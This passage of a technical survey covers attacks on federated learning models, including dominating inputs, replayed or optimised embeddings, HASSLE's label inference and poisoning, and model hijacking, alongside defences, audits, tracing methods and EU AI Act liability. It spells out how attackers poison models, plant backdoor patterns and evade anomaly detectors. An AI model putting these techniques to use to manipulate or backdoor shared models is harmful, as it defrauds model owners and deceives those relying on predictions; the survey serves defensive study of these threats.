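| Vehicle, silhouettes | 0.9% | 10.5% | 87.1% |
| MNIST, half a digit each | 0.9% | 0% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, half a photograph each | 2.6% | 0% | 91.3% |
| VQA, questions about images | 0.8% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

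(For VQA, an image had to dominate all the questions asked about it.)

The credit data is closest to the loan example, but the stealthy attack barely beat random inputs on it. Pang and colleagues report a wider gap because they compare random inputs with an attacker who has the bank's gradients and succeeds 87.6% of the time. A credit model gives most customers the same answer even without an attack, so many inputs seem to dominate it. But random inputs do not let the attacker choose the answer, and the attack reached 99.0% without the limits on each feature.

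An attacker who had no recruits and knew only the range of the other party's features still succeeded with 15.5% of inputs on MNIST and 69.3% on CIFAR-10. All these attacks begin after training, so they do not change the trained parameters.

### Replaying or generating an embedding

In the attacks that Qiu and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed IEEE journal in May 2026, the attacker replaces its embedding directly. In the replay attack, the firm saves the embeddings it sent for past applicants whom the model approved with high confidence. To get someone else approved, it sends a saved embedding instead of that person's own. The saved embedding came from a real person, which may help it pass a check for fabricated data.

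The generation attack searches for a stronger embedding. The attacker wants to reduce the gap

(highest probability of any other class) − (probability of the target class)

If the model gives "reject" 82% and "approve" 18%, the gap is 0.64, and the attack succeeds once the gap falls below 0. The attacker cannot compute the gradient of this gap because it does not have the top model or the other party's embedding. Instead, it raises one number in its own embedding by 0.01, then lowers it by 0.01, and estimates the slope from the two predictions. It does this 300 times, which takes 600 predictions.

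A loan applicant may be allowed only one application, so the attacker uses other people's records to prepare an embedding in advance for each pair of classes, such as "from reject to approve". But if only the bank can start a prediction, as in the service that Huang and colleagues describe, the attacking firm could not simply request 600 predictions.

Qiu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight datasets, including company bankruptcies, advertising clicks, film reviews and images, with the attacker holding between 10% and 90% of the features. On the three yes-or-no tasks, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time once the attacker had more than 30% of the features. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it did well only when the attacker had more than half of the features. On facial expression recognition, it reached 99% only when the attacker had 90% of them.

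The attack's success also depended on the classes involved. With 30% of each CIFAR-10 image, the attacker could turn "horse" into "deer" 87.23% of the time but into "automobile" only 0.01% of the time. The success rate was below 10% for 38 of the 90 possible pairs. A loan decision is an easier target because it has only two outcomes.

An attack's success can depend more on what the attacker's features reveal than on how many there are. In a test on Android apps, one party held each app's permissions and the other held the app's written description. The replay attack succeeded every time for the party with the permissions, but only 22.05% of the time for the party with the descriptions. The generation attack succeeded every time for both.

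In this basic version, the attacker trains honestly and leaves the parameters untouched. Qiu and colleagues also tested a version that adds poisoning, for attackers who hold few features. The attacker learns the labels of 1% of the records in the target class (50 images for CIFAR-10) and adds the same random pattern to those records' embeddings during training. The top model learns to associate the pattern with that class, so its parameters change. For an attacker with half of each CIFAR-10 image, poisoning raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%. Without either attack, the pattern almost never worked on CIFAR-10.

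A third version of the attack is for an attacker who never sees the joint predictions. The attacker knows the labels of 1% of the records in all classes, trains a substitute for the top model on those records, and also poisons the training. This version was less successful, but it still worked when the attacker had more than half of the features, or 30% on yes-or-no tasks.

### How HASSLE learns the labels

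Poisoning requires the attacker to know which training records belong to the target class, but only the bank has the labels. In HASSLE, an attack that He and Chang published in 2025, the attacker infers these labels from the gradients that the bank returns. The attacker needs the ID of only one record with the target label, which a cooperating customer might provide.

If the top model has a single layer, the gradient for a record is

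Wᵀ(s − y)

Here W holds the layer's weights, s is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Early in training, a three-class model gives each class a probability of about 1/3. The error s − y is then (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3) for a record in the first class and (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) for one in the second.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. If the weight vectors for the three classes have equal length and are at right angles to each other, gradients for records in the same class have a similarity of 1, while those for records in different classes have a similarity of −0.5. The attacker can therefore find records in the same class as the known record by comparing their gradients with its gradient.

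At first, a top model with several layers scrambles these directions because its parameters are random. The attacker therefore ignores the first pass through the data, averages the similarities over several later passes and keeps only the records with the highest averages. With a three-layer top model, all the selected records were labelled correctly on all five datasets. With five layers, only 41.6% were labelled correctly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

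### How HASSLE builds its embedding

The attacker starts with an embedding from a record in the target class and submits it in place of the real embeddings of the other records it has identified. The bank treats these as ordinary records and returns gradients, which the attacker can use to make its embedding point more strongly to the target label. The attacker applies the average correction and submits the improved embedding in the next batch, keeping its length close to normal.

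These substitutions also poison the top model, because it is repeatedly trained on the attacker's embedding paired with the target label. He and Chang acknowledge that the attack relies mainly on this effect, so HASSLE is not a parameter-free hijack. The gradients come only from records that truly belong to the target class, so they cannot train the embedding to overcome contrary evidence from the other party.

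The attacker also prepares its bottom model before the joint training starts, using self-supervised learning, a way of learning useful features from unlabelled data. This leads the top model to rely more on the attacker's embeddings. He and Chang tested the parts separately with two parties, assuming that the attacker had already identified enough records:

| Dataset | Substituting a real embedding, no poisoning | Optimised embedding with poisoning | Full HASSLE |
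|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.9% | 81.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 48.6% | 85.0% |
| ImageNette, ten kinds of object | 74.4% | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| NUS-WIDE | 14.6% | 96.7% | over 99% |
| Income, from census data | 6.1% | 96.6% | 100% |

On the last two datasets, almost all the gain came from the optimised embedding and poisoning. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain came from the preparation, which an honest party might also do. The preparation also raised the model's accuracy on its original task from 47.4% to 51.5%, so the bank might welcome it.

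HASSLE worked less well when the attacker held a smaller share of the data. With four parties holding equal shares, its success rate fell to 52.9% on CIFAR-10 and 44.4% on CIFAR-100. Qiu and colleagues found that adding parties helped their attacks, but they kept the attacker's share at 10% and divided the rest among more parties.

The attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides its own features | Trained parameters |
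|---|---|---|
| Dominating inputs | Joint predictions, and a few known records or the range of the other party's features | Untouched |
| Replay and generation, basic version | Joint predictions | Untouched |
| Replay and generation with poisoning | Some labels, and joint predictions or a substitute top model | Top model changed |
| HASSLE | Returned gradients and one record with the target label | Top model changed |

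### Inspecting the embeddings

In the horizontal case, the owner of a hijacked model receives queries from customers who may be strangers. In the vertical case, each embedding comes from a known partner, and the party that runs the top model could in principle inspect the embedding before using it. That party could also end the partnership, which would stop the attack, but the model would lose the partner's features.

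Privacy is one obstacle to defence. Qiu and colleagues point out that the system may keep embeddings encrypted during prediction, so nobody can read them. They also note that defenders usually need clean examples for comparison, but in vertical federated learning the attacker helps prepare those examples.

Even where embeddings are readable, malicious ones can look normal. Pang and colleagues grouped the outputs of the attacker's bottom model into five clusters and labelled each cluster as normal or malicious. On equal numbers of normal and malicious examples, this method was right 60% to 85% of the time at the 95% threshold, compared with 50% for guessing. Labelling the clusters also required the defender to know in advance which examples were malicious.

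He and Chang measured how far HASSLE's embeddings lay from the average and how well a simple statistical model could reconstruct them. The embeddings fell well inside the normal spread on both measures. (They state that even the most extreme ones were within one standard deviation of the average score. On NUS-WIDE, the largest distance was 4.19 and that limit was 4.05, so this is not quite true.)

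Newer work also finds these attacks hard to detect. In Huang and colleagues' attack, one party trains honestly, then adds a fixed disturbance to its data and bottom model at prediction time. This reduced the joint model's accuracy by an average of 34.49%. Existing detectors caught only 29.28% of the altered predictions, and just over half of their alarms were correct. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack that needs no trigger, found that checking the size of embeddings was not enough on complex datasets. Comparing embeddings with those from training did not help much either, because unusual but honest records can also fall outside the range seen in training.

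These detectors look for embeddings that are unlike the others, but repetition may be a better sign of an attack. A firm that uses one replayed or optimised embedding for many applicants sends the bank the same list of numbers for people with different histories. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor He and Chang report testing for repeated embeddings. An attacker might avoid such a test by adding a little noise or switching between several embeddings, and one who wants to change only a single loan decision would not need to repeat anything.

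### Limiting one party's influence

The top model could also limit each embedding's effect on the answer. If the bank in the first example capped the firm's number at 3, the firm could no longer get the worst applicant approved, because −4 + 3 gives a probability of 27%. But it could still turn the first applicant's rejection into an approval by raising the probability to 73%.

Qiu and colleagues tested a similar defence that normalises each embedding to limit the size of its values, which also makes it harder for the attacker to estimate slopes. For an attacker with 10% of the features, the generation attack's success rate on bankruptcy prediction fell from over 99% to 30%. On MNIST, with 30% of the features, it fell from 85% to 0%. But the attacks still worked when the attacker had more than half of the features, because the model then depends on that party's data for its predictions.

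They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the top model during training so that it relies less on any one pattern. Dropout did little to stop the attacks on the bankruptcy and advertising click tasks. On images, the generation attack almost failed, but the model's accuracy also fell rapidly as dropout increased. The replay attack was unaffected on images and became more successful on the other two tasks at the highest dropout setting, perhaps because dropout also weakened the honest party's features.

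Adversarial training did little to prevent dominating inputs. Pang and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks using the model's gradients fell only from 98.9% to 97.9% on CIFAR-10, and rose from 87.6% to 96.0% on the credit data. The training helped somewhat on CIFAR-10 at the stricter 99% threshold, where success fell from 44.3% to 27.8%. They attribute the poor results to the attacker's different aim, which is to outweigh whatever the other party sends rather than to cause one particular mistake.

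Training the model further on known dominating inputs worked better. It neutralised 64.2% of them on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10, and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, Pang and colleagues expect that an attacker could find new dominating inputs. The training also gives the other party more influence, which that party could later abuse. To find dominating inputs before an attacker does, Pang and colleagues built a testing tool. It found 2,320 in 92 hours, but it needs all parties to cooperate and share a measure of their influence.

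### Defences against HASSLE

He and Chang tested eight defences against HASSLE, including the check for unusual embeddings. The table below gives results for the other seven, each at its strongest setting. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is the model's score on its original task, both in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | NUS-WIDE | Income |
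|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 / 83.2 | 85.0 / 51.5 | 99.3 / 78.9 | over 99 / 66.4 | 100 / 65.4 |
| Noise added to gradients | 47.5 / 79.9 | 0 / 45.0 | 62.8 / 77.7 | 28.8 / 66.0 | 100 / 67.9 |
| Only the largest gradient values returned | 100 / 73.3 | 20.7 / 45.8 | 100 / 69.7 | 100 / 49.6 | 100 / 65.4 |
| Unlearning suspicious records | 27.5 / 81.8 | 77.6 / 50.3 | 85.7 / 77.9 | 99.4 / 65.6 | 100 / 65.5 |
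| Removing 50 neurons | 4.3 / 44.2 | 53.3 / 18.8 | 0 / 46.2 | 86.2 / 51.1 | 100 / 50.0 |
| VFLIP | 38.4 / 76.5 | 2.5 / 47.8 | 92.5 / 78.6 | 89.1 / 63.3 | 76.7 / 63.7 |
| Noise added to embeddings | 69.6 / 65.3 | 62.3 / 47.7 | 83.2 / 60.6 | 94.5 / 59.8 | 94.2 / 54.8 |
| Limiting the attacker's influence | 73.5 / 79.3 | 50.6 / 49.5 | 91.7 / 74.6 | 98.7 / 65.2 | 50.2 / 62.7 |

No defence worked on all five datasets. Adding noise to the gradients makes it harder to infer labels, but it had no effect on the Income data. With only two classes, the gradients for different labels point in opposite directions, so moderate noise probably cannot hide the difference. Returning only the largest gradient values leaves most of the direction intact.

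Unlearning identifies records that the model learns suspiciously quickly, then trains the model to forget them. It disrupted label inference on images but did not find HASSLE's embedding, which keeps changing and may appear only after the search has ended. Removing neurons stopped the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but also ruined the top model's accuracy because that model is so small.

VFLIP trains a network to reconstruct the parties' embeddings and treats embeddings that differ greatly from their reconstructions as suspicious. It almost stopped the attack on CIFAR-100 but did little on ImageNette. He and Chang consider VFLIP, noise on the gradients and limits on influence the most suitable options. They recommend protecting the labels and the final prediction together, but report no results for a combination.

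*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the network earlier, so that the bottom models have fewer layers and the top model has more. Deeper layers carry more information about the labels, so shallower bottom models reveal less. The paper reports that this protects strongly against existing label inference attacks and also improves predictions. HASSLE may be harder to stop this way because it infers the labels from gradients. On datasets other than CIFAR-100, its label inference was still at least 99% precise with the deepest top models that He and Chang tried. However, they added layers to the top model without removing any from the bottom models.

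### Recomputing a sample of predictions

The bank could also check whether the firm computed its embedding correctly, rather than whether the embedding looks normal. Huang and colleagues designed an audit called VeFIA to do this. For a secret random sample of applicants, a third-party coordinator and trusted hardware installed at the firm recompute the firm's embedding, and the bank learns whether it matches the one the firm sent. The audit uses digital fingerprints to confirm that it is checking the stored data and the version of the model that passed its tests before deployment.

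If the firm tampers with a share k of its predictions and the audit checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − k)ⁿ

Huang and colleagues report a 99.99% chance of detection once the firm tampers with more than 5.4% of predictions. That takes 166 checks by this formula. They report a running overhead of 0.56%, and training the model to protect the firm's data during the audit lowered its accuracy by 0.51%.

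The audit works best against a firm that cheats often. If the firm sold only one false approval in every 1,000 predictions, 166 checks would have about a 15% chance of finding one, and reaching a 99.99% chance would take about 9,200 checks. A replayed embedding, or one that HASSLE produces, should fail the check whenever the audit selects it, because it does not match the applicant's stored data. But the firm could put false information about an applicant into its database before the audit records the fingerprint. The recomputed embedding would then match the one the firm sent.

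## Who answers for a hijacked model and whether the hijacker can be traced

In vertical federated learning, a bank that catches a false embedding knows which partner sent it. In horizontal federated learning, a model owner who finds thousands of odd images in its query logs knows only which customer account sent them, not whether that customer was once a client that helped train the model. The hijacker may be using the model for something illegal under the owner's name.

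### Whether free computing is worth the trouble

Parasitic computing is a weak motive for HijackFL, because a client already has a copy of the model and a computer that can run it. As a rule of thumb, training on an image takes about three times as much computing as classifying it. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, clients went through their data twice per round, so a client with 1,000 images did about as much work each round as classifying 6,000 images. That is enough to read more than 600 digits with nine cloaks each. The client could run the hijack on the same computer, with no limit on queries and no record in the owner's logs.

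If the owner charges for the model's service, hijacking it could cost more than the attacker saves. At an invented price of one dollar per 1,000 images, reading 9,000 digits would cost 81 dollars, because it takes 81,000 queries. *Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024), which extends hijacking by poisoning to text, puts the cost of renting a V100 graphics processor from Google at 0.992 to 2.48 dollars an hour. A small digit classifier running on that processor could read all 9,000 images in well under an hour.

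Attackers who poison the model have more to gain, because they usually need only one query per image. *Enjoy Without Payment* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack with free-riding as an explicit aim. The attacker poisons the data that a victim uses to fine-tune a model, so that the model performs both the victim's task and the attacker's at the victim's expense.

Even then, the attacker may save nothing. *Vera Verto* hijacked a CIFAR-10 classifier to sort news articles into five topics with 94% success, and argues that parasitic computing is a greater threat for text because language models are expensive to train. But the attacker has to turn each article into an image with a program that contains BERT, a language model the attacker has already fine-tuned on that kind of article. With a small final layer added, BERT could probably classify the articles without the owner's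 model.

Free-riding makes more sense for someone who has no copy of the model and too little data to train one. SnatchML would suit this attacker because it needs only one reference image per class and one query per new image.

### How the blame reaches the owner

*Vera Verto* calls accountability the main threat of hijacking, and the weak case for parasitic computing supports that view. However, the owner will be blamed only if someone connects the illegal service to the owner's model. Visitors to the hijacker's website would not see whose model it uses. An investigator might trace its traffic to the owner, or the hijacker might reveal the connection to frame the owner. For example, the hijacker could publish cloaked images and invite anyone to send them to the owner's service and check the answers.

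The owner could reply that the model had only produced the labels "automobile" or "ship", and that the hijacker's own software supplied the cloaks and translated the labels. The training records would support this, because the model is what honest training produced. The owner's position is weaker after a hijack by poisoning, because the second task is then part of the model's parameters and an outsider cannot easily tell who put it there.

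SnatchML leaves no cloaked data as evidence, because the hijacker sends ordinary photographs. The owner could argue that almost any network would have worked, since even an untrained one could identify people in a test by Ghorbel and colleagues. That argument might clear the owner of building a face-recognition system, but the owner would still have run one.

Some harm would remain even if everyone believed the owner. If the hijacker sends stills from illegal films, the owner's computers process them and may store them in logs.

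Neither Li and colleagues nor Ghorbel and colleagues describe a real incident. Ghorbel and colleagues attacked only models they had put on Amazon's SageMaker platform themselves, and they disclosed their findings to Amazon. A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that nobody hijacks models this way, because an owner who does not examine queries would have no reason to notice.

### When the owner is the hijacker

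In the reverse case, a company misuses its own emotion-recognition model to identify people on its security cameras. Ghorbel and colleagues point out that if a regulator asks questions, the company can refer to the trustworthy vendor that supplied the model.

Such a company might have a staff-card photograph of everyone it wanted to track. To test whether such photographs would be enough, Ghorbel and colleagues used only neutral faces as references and tried to recognise the same people showing emotions. A small convolutional network reached nearly 100% accuracy on two datasets, one of nine celebrities and one of 47 computer-generated people. But these were easy tests. An image generator had made the celebrities' emotional faces from their neutral photographs, so the images of each person were probably more alike than photographs taken on different days.

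Evidence of such misuse would be in the software and data around the model, such as named reference photographs, a program that compares features, and a record of where each person went. Emotion recognition needs none of these, so an audit should cover what the company does with the model's outputs.

The company might also have trained the model itself, with its customers' phones as clients. Those customers would have helped build a system that could later identify them, and they could not discover this by inspecting the model.

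### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Under Article 25, a third party who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk counts as its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under a July 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

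How these articles would apply to a hijacker is open to interpretation. HijackFL seems to fit the wording about altering a system's use, but a classifier of animals and vehicles is not normally high-risk, so Article 15 would not oblige its owner to prevent the attack. A hijacker who used such a classifier to identify faces in public might become a provider under Article 25. However, the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the original provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and a secret hijacker changes none of these. Even if Article 25 did apply, it would help the owner little in practice while the hijacker remained unknown.

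The company with the cameras is easier to hold responsible, because a regulator knows who it is and it chose how to use the model. The Act prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. It also prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, so even the model's original task could be illegal. Both prohibitions apply even if the model came from a reputable vendor.

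### Tracing a client who poisoned the model

After a poisoning attack, an investigator has the altered model and perhaps the clients' stored updates or data. *UTrace* (2024) describes methods for tracing a misclassified input back to the users responsible. One is to remove the effect of a user's data from the model and check whether this corrects the mistake. This can fail when several users supplied poisoned data, because removing one user's data leaves the others' in place.

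*UTrace* uses gradients instead. Poison that teaches the model a particular wrong answer has to push the parameters in a direction that makes this answer more likely. For one small training step on client i's data, the effect on the suspicious input is roughly

change in loss ≈ −η × (g · gᵢ)

Here g is the gradient of the loss for the suspicious input with the attacker's chosen answer as the label, gᵢ is the gradient for the client's data, and η is the learning rate. A large positive product means the client's data made the attacker's answer more likely.

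*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) introduced FLForensics, which it describes as the first method for tracing the clients that poisoned a federated model. The paper reports accurate tracing on several datasets, even against attackers who adapt to the method.

These methods would not help against HijackFL. Suppose the suspicious input is a cloaked digit that the model classified as a ship. Removing the hijacker's honest contribution would change the model only slightly, and the cloak would probably still work. Gradients could even lead the investigator to the wrong client. The cloaked digit has features like those of a ship, so the clients who did most to make the model answer "ship" are probably those with many photographs of ships. If g is (3, 1), a client with many ships might have a gradient of (2, 1), and the hijacker, who has few, might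 have (0.5, −0.5). The products are 7 and 1, so the innocent client looks more suspicious. (These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have tried such methods on HijackFL.)

The investigator still has the logged queries. *NeuroTrace* (2026) detects adversarial examples from a record of the activity inside a model as it processes an input. The method worked on image and malware classifiers, but recording causes delays, so the method suits investigations after an attack better than live use. It might help an owner prove that someone had crafted the images in the logged queries, although its developers did not test it against attackers who try to evade it. It would not show who crafted them, and a hijacker may have opened the account under a false name.

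### Marked copies

The server could trace a cloaked image to a client by giving each client a slightly different copy of the model. An image crafted on one copy would then contain signs of which copy was used. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for companies that sell one model to many buyers, any of whom might use their copy to attack the others.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, added a small network called a tracer to each copy:

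Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α × Tᵢ(x)

Here C(x) is the list of class scores from the classifier that all copies share, Tᵢ(x) is the list from the tracer in copy i, and α is the tracer's weight, which was at most 0.15 in the tracing tests. Small changes to an image alter the tracer's scores sharply, so an attacker who searches for an adversarial example tends to exploit the tracer more than the classifier. All tracers compute the same scores but assign them to the classes in a different order, so attacking each copy gives a different result.

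The investigator runs the crafted image through every tracer. For each one, the investigator takes the score for the class that the attacker obtained and subtracts the score for the runner-up. For an altered truck that a copy classified as a ship, the results might be:

| Copy | Tracer's score for ship | Tracer's score for truck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
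| 3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

Copy 2 has the largest difference, so it is the likely source. With five copies of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues report a tracing accuracy of more than 97%, compared with 20% for guessing. At α = 0.15, the tracer lowered accuracy on ordinary images only from 94.30% to 94.07%.

Fang and colleagues allowed any two orderings to agree in at most one position, which limits the number of copies. No two orderings can begin with the same two classes, so ten classes allow at most 10 × 9 = 90 copies. That might be enough for the 50 clients in HijackFL's experiments, but not for a federation of thousands of phones. Allowing more overlap would provide more copies but make tracing less accurate.

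Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, marked the images instead. Each copy of the model ignores its own random set of pixels, so an attacker using that copy has little reason to change them. The investigator compares the crafted image with the original and looks for the copy whose ignored pixels changed least. Their other version does not need the original. Comparing with the original would probably fail on HijackFL, because it starts each cloak as random noise and blends it into the whole image. The ignored pixels would keep that noise at half strength, so they would change too.

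*Sitatapatra* (2019), an earlier method, attributed adversarial examples to the right model 90% of the time when the attacker used one simple technique. Accuracy fell to 81% and 85% when there were more techniques to recognise. It was also difficult to train many models that were different enough from each other.

### Marks in a federation

Fang and colleagues assume that buyers can query their copies but cannot read the parameters. But a federated client can usually read and train its copy, so it could find the tracer, remove it and compute its cloaks on the shared classifier alone. If its copy ignores certain pixels, the client could identify them and fill them with random values.

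The server could try to hide the mark among the ordinary parameters. Let mᵢ be the mark for client i and uᵢ the change that the client's training makes. The client receives G + mᵢ, trains it into G + mᵢ + uᵢ and returns the difference:

(G + mᵢ + uᵢ) − (G + mᵢ) = uᵢ

The mark cancels out, so averaging the updates adds no marks to the global model. But the clients now start each round from different parameters, and McMahan and colleagues found that a common starting point can be essential for averaging. The marks would therefore have to be small, and a small mark may leave no recognisable sign in a cloak.

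Attackers can also use averaging to weaken the marks. If two clients average their copies, they get G + (m₁ + m₂)/2, in which each mark has half its original strength, and with ten clients each mark would have a tenth. If the server gave a client a new mark every round, the client could weaken the marks on its own by averaging several late copies. Colluding attackers can also average crafted images instead of models. In a student project, *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024) explain that this defeats the method by Cheng and colleagues, because a pixel that one copy ignores may change in another attacker's image. They propose choosing the ignored pixels so that those common to all the colluders' copies identify the group.

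Tracing is also harder because a cloak has to transfer to the final model, which does not contain the client's mark. Any part of the cloak that exploits the mark is therefore useless to the attacker. A client that computed each cloak on several differently marked copies at once would tend to remove those parts, even if it wasn't trying to avoid detection.

Larger differences between copies could stop the cloaks from transferring at all, which would make tracing unnecessary. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to achieve this in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. One of their methods adds steep bumps and holes to a model's outputs, in different places for each buyer, so that an attacker's search ends at a weakness that other copies do not share. In a test on traffic signs with one attack method, 0.5% of attacks succeeded on another copy,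 compared with 6.5% for models trained separately. The protection weakened gradually as more buyers combined their copies.

Those figures may be too optimistic for HijackFL. The attack in that test, HopSkipJump, looks for a small change that just crosses the boundary between two classes, so a slight shift in the boundary can defeat it. HijackFL aims for features that make the model almost certain of a class, so its cloaks should tolerate larger shifts. Zhang and colleagues also assume that buyers cannot read the model, and their copies come from a finished model that nobody trains further.

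Any tracing result would need careful handling as evidence, because the method by Fang and colleagues always selects the copy with the largest difference, even if the attacker used none of them. An outsider who made cloaks on a separate model could therefore get an innocent client expelled. The server could require a minimum difference before accusing anyone and combine results from many queries. But queries that reuse the same cloaks add little new evidence, so thousands of digits blended with the same nine cloaks should count as closer to nine pieces of evidence than to thousands.

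### Fingerprints for a suspect model

If a client runs the hijack on its own copy, the owner might still find a suspicious online service and use a fingerprint to help check whether it contains the federated model. A fingerprint is a set of inputs to which the owner's model responds distinctively. *FedRight* (2023), a method for protecting the copyright of federated models, builds on the idea of using adversarial examples as fingerprints. The owner keeps the examples secret, sends them to the suspect model and compares its answers with the original's.

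This comparison is difficult when the suspect model performs a different task. In *UniReFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) considered a thief who keeps a stolen model's feature extractor, replaces the final part and trains the result for a new task. They prepared 100 slightly altered images in ten groups. Unrelated models should give varied answers to the images in each group, but the stolen model should give similar ones, even after the thief has changed its task from, say, classifying images to outlining objects.

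Geng and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a stolen model scores higher than an independent one, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.8 for all 18 combinations of dataset and task change, and at least 0.97 for 13 of them. The method was much weaker when the thief trained a new model to imitate the stolen one. For image classifiers, the AUC was then between 0.45 and 0.56, about the same as guessing.

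Fingerprinting the model on the owner's own service would not help to find a HijackFL attacker, because it would only confirm that the owner's model was running there. On the attacker's service, *UniReFP* would need answers in classes that the original model also knows, such as "dog" or "car". A service that returns only digits does not provide them, and it may blend cloaks into the fingerprint images before the model processes them. Even a clear match would show only that the model came from the federation, not which client had used it, unless the copies were marked.
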